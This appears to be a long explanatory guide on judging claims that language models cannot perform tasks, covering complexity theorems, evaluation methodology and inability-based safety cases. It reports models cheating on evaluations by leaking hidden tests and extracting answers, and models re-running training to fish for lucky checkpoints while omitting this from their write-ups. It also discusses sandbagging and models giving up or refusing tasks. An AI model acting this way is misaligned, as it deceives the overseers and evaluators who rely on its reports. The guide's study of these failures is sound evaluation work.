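The evidence does not establish a fundamental barrier to reasoning, but a narrower claim survives every objection. It should name the models, because Gemini 2.5 Pro coped with River Crossing puzzles that defeated others. It should concern a size such as 10 disks, where the answer fits easily within the token limit. It has to exclude voting and outside checks, which MAKER used, and programs, which Lawsen allowed. It also can't say "never", since 25 failures leave room for a success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence. With those conditions filled in, the claim reads:

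*With Apple's prompt, a temperature of 1, at most 64,000 tokens and no code or outside checks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 each write out a correct solution to the 10-disk Tower of Hanoi in fewer than 12% of single attempts.*

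## What mathematical proofs of impossibility assume

The claim about the 10-disk puzzle covers two models and one setup. A mathematical proof can cover every model of a given design, including models nobody has trained, so theorems are the strongest claims that a model cannot perform a task. But each theorem describes an idealised model with limited resources, such as a fixed number of layers or no room for intermediate steps. If a real system has more of these resources than the theorem assumes, the proof doesn't apply to it.

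### A transformer as a circuit

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at the same time. A longer text doesn't add layers, so a 60-layer model does 60 rounds of processing before it produces its next token, whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 100,000.

Theorists study what such a model can compute by comparing it with a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows polynomially (no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). In these circuits, each gate checks whether the number of 1s among its inputs reaches some threshold.

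A TC0 circuit consists of simple gates arranged in layers. Each gate counts the "yes" signals among its inputs and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on the count. A circuit for a larger input may use more gates but not more layers. One layer is enough to decide a two-candidate election, and a fixed number of layers is enough to multiply two numbers of any length. Nobody knows how such a circuit could follow a shell game with five cups, however many swaps are made.

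In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that if a transformer's internal numbers have logarithmic precision and it answers without generating intermediate steps, it can solve only problems in TC0. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to store a token's position (about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens and 20 for a million). The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot remove the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallel processing, which also makes transformers practical to train at a large scale.

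The theorem concerns exact solutions to sufficiently long inputs, so θ, the required success rate in the full form of an inability claim, is 100%. A model that gave a wrong answer to one input in a billion would be consistent with the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups in a row hide the letters A to E, and someone repeatedly picks two positions and swaps the cups there. The task is to give the final order of the letters.

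| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 4 | A E D C B |
| 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
| 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

A model that writes out this table only has to apply one swap to the previous row to get the next. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 rows, but later rows are no harder to write than earlier ones.

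A model that answers immediately has to combine all the cup swaps inside its layers. It could merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then keep merging those in pairs until one is left. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million, so a long enough list will need more rounds than any fixed number of layers. Known methods need only a fixed number of rounds for four cups or fewer, but theorists know of no such method for five and expect that none exists.

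Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects, a version of this task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five answers. With written steps, the models could solve the task. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the team also trained models on the intermediate results without letting them write steps. Those models still did badly.

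*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar experiment. Small transformers with a chain of thought answered correctly at every input length, but they did no better than chance when the researchers erased the chain. Open-weight reasoning models also lost their advantage without the chain.

The TC0 theorem probably doesn't explain failures on short lists of swaps. If one layer could do one round of merging, 40 layers could handle about a trillion swaps, far more than any context window can hold. So weights that solve lists of realistic length in one pass may exist, even if training doesn't find them.

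### Which results depend on conjectures

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that these transformers can only solve problems in TC0. Concluding that such a transformer can't solve a particular problem also requires knowing that the problem lies outside TC0, which nobody has proved for most problems of interest.

For the five cups, the proof of impossibility depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, a class of problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The mathematician David Barrington proved in 1986 that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. Tracking the cups is therefore outside TC0 if the two classes differ, but a fixed number of rounds is enough if they are the same.

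Other results need weaker conjectures. P is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal show that transformers without written steps can't solve all systems of linear equations if TC0 differs from P. These transformers also can't solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, if TC0 differs from NP. Since TC0 lies inside P, a proof that P ≠ NP would establish the result for satisfiability, but not the one for the cups.

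Most complexity theorists believe these conjectures, but such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard form of satisfiability takes exponential time. Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other hardness results, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Those results have lost that support, but Fortnow notes that they aren't necessarily false. The theorems about TC0 don't depend on the hypothesis.

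A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating P from NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, up from 95% after the exponential time hypothesis was disproved.

At least one limit doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Real models store numbers with a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision and no written steps stays within AC0, a smaller class whose circuits can't compute a majority vote. AC0 circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, so such a transformer must fail at this when the string is long enough. More precision wouldn't help much with harder problems, since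 *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the TC0 limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

### What written steps change

Theorists have shown why a chain of thought can turn failures into successes, as it did in the experiments described in earlier sections. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that transformers of constant size can solve two basic mathematical tasks by writing out the derivations in ordinary notation.

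Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, each new token records the output of one gate. To compute the next gate, the model looks up the two earlier values it needs and combines them. Each result goes back into the input, so the model can use all its layers again for the next step, and the depth of the whole computation grows with the number of steps.

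*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the number of steps matters. In the table, n is the length of the input, and the limits in the first two rows again assume standard conjectures.

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0, so not the five cups |
| About log n | 10 | Little more; it still can't tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
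| About n | 1,000 | Follow the five cups, or simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states |
| About n² | 1 million | Find out whether a route exists in such a network |
| Any polynomial number | 1 billion for n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

A few chain-of-thought steps add little to what a transformer can compute, because a circuit can try every possible chain in parallel. Ten steps with two possible tokens each allow only 1,024 chains, but 1,000 steps allow more chains than there are atoms in the observable universe. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

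These positive results also depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and slightly modify the standard architecture. They also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. For example, if the number of steps grows with the cube of the input length, a 1,000-token input takes a billion steps, which few users could pay for.

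### How many steps a problem needs

A lower bound on the number of steps means that a model capped at fewer steps must fail, however good its weights are. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves such bounds for models in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position instead of blending information from many.

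*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises results showing that multiplication, finding a median and checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s all need a number of steps at least proportional to the length of the input. Checking whether a route exists in a one-way network without loops needs at least on the order of E × log V steps, where E is the number of connections and V the number of points. For a network with 1,000 points and 5,000 connections, that is about 50,000 steps times an unspecified constant, so an evaluator can't convert the bound directly into a token budget. The bound does show that a fixed budget will fail once the networks are large enough. The open-weight models in *Ceiling of a Task* fit this pattern, since a chain of limited length helped them less as the input grew.

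Multiplication and the odd-or-even test are both in TC0, so the TC0 theorem does not rule out a transformer doing them without written steps. Amiri and colleagues point out that in experiments, transformers seem to need written steps anyway, so a task being in TC0 does not guarantee that a real model will succeed at it.

### Function composition in the press

To give the birth date of Frédéric Chopin's father, a model has to identify the father as Nicolas Chopin and then look up his birth date. Mathematicians call this function composition, because the output of one function is the input to the next. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* uses the example to explain work by Binghui Peng, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues.

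Peng and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can't solve a composition task if it has fewer parameters than the size of the domain, which measures how much information the questions involve. Modern models have dozens of layers, so they used a conjecture from complexity theory to extend the limit to deeper transformers. In December 2024, Peng and other colleagues proved, without relying on a conjecture, that transformers with several layers can't solve certain complicated composition tasks.

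Quanta Magazine presented these results as a "hard limit" and concluded that some compositional problems "will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". Peng's explanation in the article is more careful. He says that a larger model can solve much harder problems, but that if the problems grow as well, they become too hard again. The fact that every model has some problem too large for it doesn't imply that any single problem is too large for all models. For example, a nine-digit sum is too long for an eight-digit calculator, but a calculator with a larger display can show it.

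The headline's claim is also weaker when a model can write out intermediate steps. A model that first writes "Nicolas Chopin" has replaced a composed question with two simple ones. The article does discuss chain of thought, and quotes Haotian Ye, a co-author of Feng and colleagues' paper, who warns that their proof doesn't mean real models will solve the harder problems. It then describes chain of thought as merely a way to extend "pattern matching", an interpretation that the theorems don't establish.

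Quanta Magazine reports experiments by Nouha Dziri's team in which GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time in early 2023, and four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The TC0 theorem doesn't predict these failures, because multiplication is in TC0.

### From transformers to agents

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 list of problems that transformers can't solve perfectly includes AI planning. Their proof doesn't show that agents can't plan, because it excludes models that read their own output, and an agent does that at every turn. An agent can also run programs and store results outside the model, as MAKER did with the disk positions in the Tower of Hanoi.

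Complexity theory limits agents in another way. If P ≠ NP, no agent can solve every satisfiability problem in a polynomial number of steps, and general planning is at least as hard. The same limit applies to every conventional program, including any the agent might call, so it gives no reason to expect less of language models than of other software. It also concerns the hardest cases, and companies use software every day to schedule flights and deliveries even though the general problems are this hard.

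### Premises to check

Someone who cites an impossibility theorem as evidence about a real system should compare the system with the theorem's premises.

| Premise | What to check |
|---|---|
| Depth | Does the proof fix the number of layers while the input grows? How long must an input be before the limit takes effect? |
| Precision | Does the proof assume a fixed number of bits, a logarithmic number or unlimited precision? |
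| Number of steps | May the model write intermediate tokens, and how many for an input of this length? |
| External memory | Can the system store results outside the context window or run other programs? |
| Worst or typical case | Must the model solve every input, or only the kind that users have? |
| Exact or approximate success | Does one error count as failure, or does the proof limit the model's accuracy? |
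| Training | Is the result about all possible weights or about weights that training is likely to find? |

Worst and typical cases can differ greatly. In a large random network with many connections, a route between two given points nearly always exists, so a program that always answers "yes" will be right almost every time without solving the problem. A theorem that rules out perfect success does not rule out that accuracy. *Ceiling of a Task* avoids part of this difficulty by proving limits on accuracy.

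If a proof shows that no weights can solve a problem, the result holds however developers train the model. But a proof that suitable weights exist is weak evidence that any existing model can do the task, because training may not find them. Even with such a proof, an evaluator would still have to test whether a particular model can keep track of five cups through 1,000 swaps.

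## How to find and justify the assumptions behind a negative result

When a model fails a test, an evaluator can often find out why before claiming that the model can't do the task. The work takes six steps:

1. Write out the full setup.
2. Read the transcripts and sort the failures by cause.
3. Change one resource at a time, then several together.
4. Check whether the score was still rising when the budget ran out.
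5. Run a positive control, a test that should succeed if the procedure works.
6. State what the result still leaves open.

Readers of someone else's result can use the same list to see which assumptions nobody checked.

### Writing out the setup

An AISI case study shows how much there is to record. AISI tested nine models on cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

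| Part of the setup | What AISI used |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 71, from novice to expert level |
| Attempts | 10 per model on each task |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens, or less if the context window filled up first |
| Tools | Python, a command line, two tools for analysing compiled programs and one for submitting flags |
| Feedback | Whether each submitted flag was right, with no limit on submissions |
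| Reasoning | "High", with up to 4,096 tokens per message |
| Memory | Earlier messages stayed in the context, but earlier reasoning did not |
| Prompting | The scaffold told the model to continue whenever it replied without using a tool |

Such a list records what the evaluators intended, which may differ from what happened. AISI set reasoning to "high", but the reasoning models from one of the two developers did little reasoning. The scaffold also discarded earlier reasoning, and OpenAI later blamed the same practice for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3.

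### Reading transcripts and sorting failures

AISI's test produced 6,390 transcripts, too many to read closely. The team read a sample of failures, then counted messages and tool calls, searched for key phrases and had another language model label some of the messages.

The counts showed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model usually entered its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether the model could solve tasks the model had never attempted. Three other models stopped after an initial effort and either asked the user for help or declared the task impossible.

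Under METR's (2024) guidelines for such failures, the evaluator first improves the setup on practice tasks, then runs the final test on different tasks. How the evaluator treats each failure depends on how easily someone could fix it.

| Type of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A refusal, a scoring error, or a wrong token limit that ends the run early | Fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success |
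| Real | Faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, or losing track of earlier information | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but count it as a failure in the final test |
| Tradeoff | Checking every step so carefully that the tokens run out | Treat it as spurious, or look for a general fix on the practice tasks and count what remains as failure |

A failure is probably spurious if the errors are consistently in the same direction and an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct them. By that standard, if a model always underestimates how many tokens a job will take, the failure is spurious, and a line in the prompt might fix it. If the model's estimates are too high on some jobs and too low on others, the failure is real.

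METR lets evaluators count a spurious failure as a success. This suits a safety test because it is more likely to overestimate the model's ability than to underestimate it, but it is a poor basis for saying what the model can do. Suppose a model refuses eight of the 20 program repairs in the invented test and makes real mistakes on the other 12. It scores 0% if refusals count as failures and 40% if they count as successes. To learn how the model would have done on the eight repairs it refused, the evaluator has to find a prompt the model accepts and run them again.

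METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave differently. In its guide to evaluating autonomous capabilities, METR warns that the procedure is labour-intensive. The procedure can underestimate a model if evaluators miss easily fixable failures, and overestimate it if they treat real failures as spurious.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) sort failures by cause. They define competence as the computational capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, and call anything else that lowers performance an auxiliary factor. The three kinds of auxiliary factor are extra task demands (such as the answer formats discussed earlier), too little computation at test time, and interference inside the network. For example, a network trained on a form of addition can contain a correct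 general method and still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere with it.

Researchers can find it hard to agree on which of a task's demands are extra to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without tools.

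If someone suggests that a model failed only because the task also required counting, an evaluator can test this by measuring counting separately and then letting the model run code. If code restores the score, that explanation is probably right. Without such a test, people could blame almost any failure on an extra demand of the task.

The two classifications can give different results. Interference inside a network may have no easy fix, so the resulting errors would probably count as real under METR's guidelines, but Millière and Rathkopf see them as hiding a competence that the model has. METR's classification is more useful for predicting what users can get from a model, and Millière and Rathkopf's is more useful for studying what the model has learned.

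### Changing the resources

Suppose the evaluator now repeats the program repair test with a larger budget, with code execution and with both. These invented results show the number of repairs that succeed out of 20:

| Tokens per attempt | Without code execution | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 million | 1 | 11 |

Letting a model run its code and giving it more tokens would each seem to matter little if tried alone. The model needs tokens to read the error messages and try again, and extra tokens help little if it can't test its repairs.

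Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a setup with seven parts and two options for each has 128 combinations. Starting with a setup that gives the model plenty of every resource often takes fewer tests. If the model succeeds, the evaluator can remove one resource at a time to see which it needed. If it fails, the evaluator should still try a simpler setup, because models can lose correct answers during long runs and weaker models can struggle with complex scaffolds.

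Changing the budget may also change how a model approaches a task. METR compares this to a person approaching a job differently with a week than with a day. It recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how the evaluator will score them.

### Is the score still rising?

The change in a score over the last doubling of the budget shows whether the score has levelled off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A failure below such a budget may reflect the test's budget more than the model's ability.

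As a rough guide, AISI says an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. These round figures rise faster than the trend AISI fitted to its data, so they can't replace a test. But if a skilled person needs an hour for each program repair, 100,000 tokens was probably far too few.

Which number to report depends on the claim. METR's 2026 note on metrics treats an agent's score as a function of spending, s_A(x), and a person's score as another, s_H(x). Spending can mean money, time or tokens. Here is an invented example:

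| Spending | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 5 |
| $100 | 50 | 45 |
| $1,000 | 51 | 80 |

The score at a fixed budget supports a claim about that budget, for instance that the agent scores no higher than 40 for $10. METR considers this sufficient if the curve flattens early. The plateau score, here about 51, supports the broader claim that further spending under this setup would add little. If the curve never flattens, there is no plateau score to report.

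To claim that the agent can't replace a person, an evaluator has to compare the two curves. METR's expenditure horizon is the highest level of spending at which the agent still does at least as well as a person:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

If scores rise evenly between the rows on a logarithmic scale, the curves cross at about $140. The agent is the better choice below that amount, and the person is better above it. METR warns that the crossing point is unstable when the curves have similar slopes, and that the curves never cross if the agent is better at every level of spending.

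### Running a positive control

An evaluator can check a test of an AI model by including easier tasks, much as chemists check a test for a substance on a sample they know contains it. If the model in the program repair test also fails to replace a missing bracket, the evaluator should suspect the instructions, the tools or the scoring before concluding anything about harder repairs.

METR's elicitation guidelines recommend checking how success varies with difficulty. An agent should solve nearly all of the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses.

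Another control is to run the same test on a model that other evidence shows to have the ability. This can reveal that a task is impossible, as some River Crossing puzzles were. But the second model's success does not show that the prompt and tools suit the model under test.

METR also suggests using password-locked models, like those described earlier, to estimate how likely an evaluation is to reveal an ability that exists. If the evaluation reveals the hidden ability in 18 of 20 locked models, a reasonable first estimate is 90%. The real figure may be lower, because these models may be unusually easy to unlock.

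### How many runs are enough?

Even when every run fails, the zero-success bound allows for a success rate above zero, and more runs lower the bound. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for deciding during a test whether further runs are worthwhile.

After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability, normally 97%. It stops collecting data when

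upper limit − lower limit < δ

where δ is the precision that the evaluator wants, such as 5 percentage points. It can also stop when the interval has almost ceased to shrink. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, where one rare success could matter a great deal, the tool multiplies the width by five before comparing it with δ. The interval then has to be narrower than 1 point instead of 5.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of these trials, with an average of 81%, and changed the average score by only 0.6 points. The largest change was 2.2 points. A test with fewer planned trials would save less.

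These results are limited evidence about inability claims. The tasks were exam questions and writing assignments, not long agent runs. The lowest success rate in the main experiment was about 5%, too high to trigger the extra caution for rare successes. Pilditch tested that caution separately.

The experiment also shows that a precisely measured low score can be caused by a limit the evaluator chose. To produce low, medium and high scores on the writing tasks, Pilditch limited Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens. The largest saving came in a setting with the 50-token limit, where optstop needed only 54 trials to estimate the score precisely.

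If the 20 program repairs are a random sample, a complete statement would be that, with 95% confidence, the model solves fewer than 14% of such repairs in one attempt with 100,000 tokens and no code execution. It should add that the model solved 11 of 20 with a million tokens and code execution.

### Good reasons to limit resources

An evaluator can limit a model's resources as part of the question being tested, as long as those limits are included in the claim.

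| Reason for the limit | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Matching real use | This product won't do the task for its users |
| Matching what someone could afford | A person with these resources can't get the model to do the task |
| Comparing models fairly | One model does better than another under these conditions |
| Isolating one mechanism | The model can't do the task without, for example, written reasoning |
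| Saving money | The model did not succeed within the budget that the evaluator could afford |

The resources available to someone using a model include more than tokens. METR's guidelines say that a person who steals or downloads a model's weights can also fine-tune it, so a test of that risk has to include fine-tuning. If nobody outside the company can obtain the weights, evaluators may leave fine-tuning out, but METR thinks it is still hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools could achieve. Claims about what someone could afford also need a date, because costs fall quickly.

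A limit that helps compare models can hide what they can do. METR cites an AISI test that kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. The cap made it possible to rank the models, but a failure under it was weak evidence of inability. Equal token caps may also be unfair in some ways, since some models cost more per token than others.

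Pilditch notes that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Cost is a good reason to stop testing, but it is not evidence that the model would have failed with a larger budget.

### Comparing models with people

When comparing a model with people, researchers should also equate the constraints on both before inferring that their underlying abilities differ, as *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues (Firestone, 2020). The paper's examples come from image classification, but unequal constraints are also a problem in language tasks.

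Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those the people had seen.

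Identical conditions can place unequal demands on people and models. In the puzzles with a reordered alphabet, people could look back at the letters and may have found counting easy, while counting was hard for models. A fair comparison may therefore have to give a model some help that people don't need. An evaluator who gives this help should say so, because the result then supports a claim about reasoning by analogy, not about solving the whole puzzle unaided.

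### Checking the successes

Giving a model more freedom also gives it more ways to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

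METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given because it is beyond the test's reliable range |

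Counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it didn't do. But counting it as failure can lead to a false claim that the model is incapable, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the resulting estimates robust. It noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so one remedy is to close the loophole, clarify the rules and run the task again.

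Luck can also produce false successes. In its guidelines, METR advises checking tasks on which scores vary wildly between runs, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. To detect memorised answers, it suggests looking for long passages copied from known solutions, or for a working program that appears all at once when the task should take several rounds of debugging. METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation before an evaluator excludes a high score. Otherwise, evaluators could protect an inability claim by discarding every success that contradicts it.

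### A worked example

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent a new way to train AI. The models had to develop a method that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

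| Blank in the claim | What Epoch AI used |
|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper |
| Task | Invent, program and test a training method without human help |
| Resources | 3,000 GPU-hours for each model, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip |
| Tools | Software for running experiments, but no internet access |
| Success | A gain comparable to SDPO's |

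A complete claim would also give the token budget, the scaffold and the number of independent runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. In its notes, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Epoch AI excluded the gains from these repeats, which would otherwise have been false successes.

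The ban on internet access was justified, because a model that could look up SDPO would not have had to invent anything. But human researchers can read new papers while they work, so the test does not show what the models could do with the same access. The comparison is also unequal because SDPO worked well enough to publish, and many human projects never produce a method that does. A fairer test of whether models can match people would give several researchers the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

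Epoch AI also ran something close to a positive control. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of SDPO but did not match its published score. Neither did Fable 5 when it had the text of the paper. Owen and Bye infer that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. Something in the setup may instead have made the published score hard to reach. An evaluator could test this by running the original SDPO code in the same environment with the same budget. If the code reached the published score, the environment would not be the obstacle.

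The agents could also give up before using their full budgets. If one stopped with many GPU-hours left, that would count as a spurious failure under METR's guidelines, and a scaffold that prompted it to continue might change the result. Even if both agents used their full budgets, the result would measure their capability only at 3,000 GPU-hours.

The narrowest claim that the experiment supports is a record of what happened:

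*In Epoch AI's experiment, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 invented a training method that matched SDPO's gain.*

The broadest claim it can reasonably support is about reliability:

*With about 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and no human help, users can't count on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as SDPO, or to report accurately whether they have.*

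Without more runs, the wording should be no stronger than "can't count on", because a single failure by each model would be compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. Owen and Bye go further, concluding that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". They call their results early and plan to repeat the test, but their conclusion covers all AI research and every current model, while the experiment concerned one kind of invention. Supporting that conclusion would require tests on many research problems, with larger budgets and newer models. The choice of models matters especially because METR reported a month later that these capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

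## How developers and evaluators support claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The inability claims with the highest stakes are those developers make when deciding whether to release a model. Developers may put these claims in a safety case, the structured argument for safety described earlier. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

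In an inability argument, the developer reasons that a model is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so and there were no safeguards. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable and relies on safeguards to prevent the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments but would need other kinds once their models crossed dangerous thresholds.

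### Six premises

*Safety Cases* breaks the inability argument into six premises. The right-hand column adds an assumption about resources that each one involves.

| Premise | Assumption about resources |
|---|---|
| Testers have identified how users or the model could cause the harm | Attackers may have the weights and face no safeguards |
| A model that fails the test tasks can't carry out those plans | The tests allow the tools, tokens and attempts that a real attack could use |
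| The model fails the tasks even after fine-tuning | The testers have enough good training examples |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability | No tool or scaffold would reveal much more |
| The model will stay incapable while it is in use | Later tools, training or cheaper computing won't change the result |
| The testers are about as good as attackers at finding harmful strategies | Attackers don't have far more time, money or secret data |

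The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to hold even if someone runs the model on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. *Safety Cases* accepts that testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task. They must therefore argue either that better scaffolds will add too little to make the model dangerous, or that they will notice improvements and test again.

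An argument can be weak even if each of its premises is plausible. If six independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty, so the remaining 26% is not the chance of a catastrophe.

### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with a broad claim and replace it with narrower ones until test results can support it. In simplified form, one branch goes like this:

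1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
3. It can't do so on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the goal is to find hidden text.
4. It scored below the apprentice level when evaluators ran those tasks.
5. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability, as far as this risk requires.

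Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. An attacker with little skill may still have plenty of money, so a test meant to represent a novice should not automatically have a small token budget.

The last step contains most of the assumptions about the setup. How hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker they have in mind. For the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend trying better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and further effort brings little improvement. Their list doesn't include a larger token budget or more attempts. This omission mattered less in 2024, when many models soon stopped benefiting from extra tokens, but it would be serious now.

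The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Outsiders may discover a better technique and keep it secret. A government with a private database of software flaws may be able to fine-tune the model on better examples than the evaluators have. To allow for secret techniques and data, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold conservatively.

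The safety margin has to cover both what the test missed and what may improve before the next one:

measured score + possible elicitation gap + expected improvement < danger threshold

Suppose a model scores 25% on a test where 60% would indicate a dangerous capability. If better elicitation might add 15 points and new tools another 10 before the next test, the total is 50%, which is still below the threshold. If the evaluators then learn that a tenfold larger token budget adds 12 more points, the total is 62%, and they can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability, although its measured score is still 25%.

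Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A larger budget wouldn't solve that problem. Fine-tuning might, but it can fail if the examples don't suit the model.

### What the companies' frameworks require

Leading developers publish frameworks that explain how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of these frameworks, found that only seven companies' policies had a section on elicitation, although at least twelve companies had published a policy.

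The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
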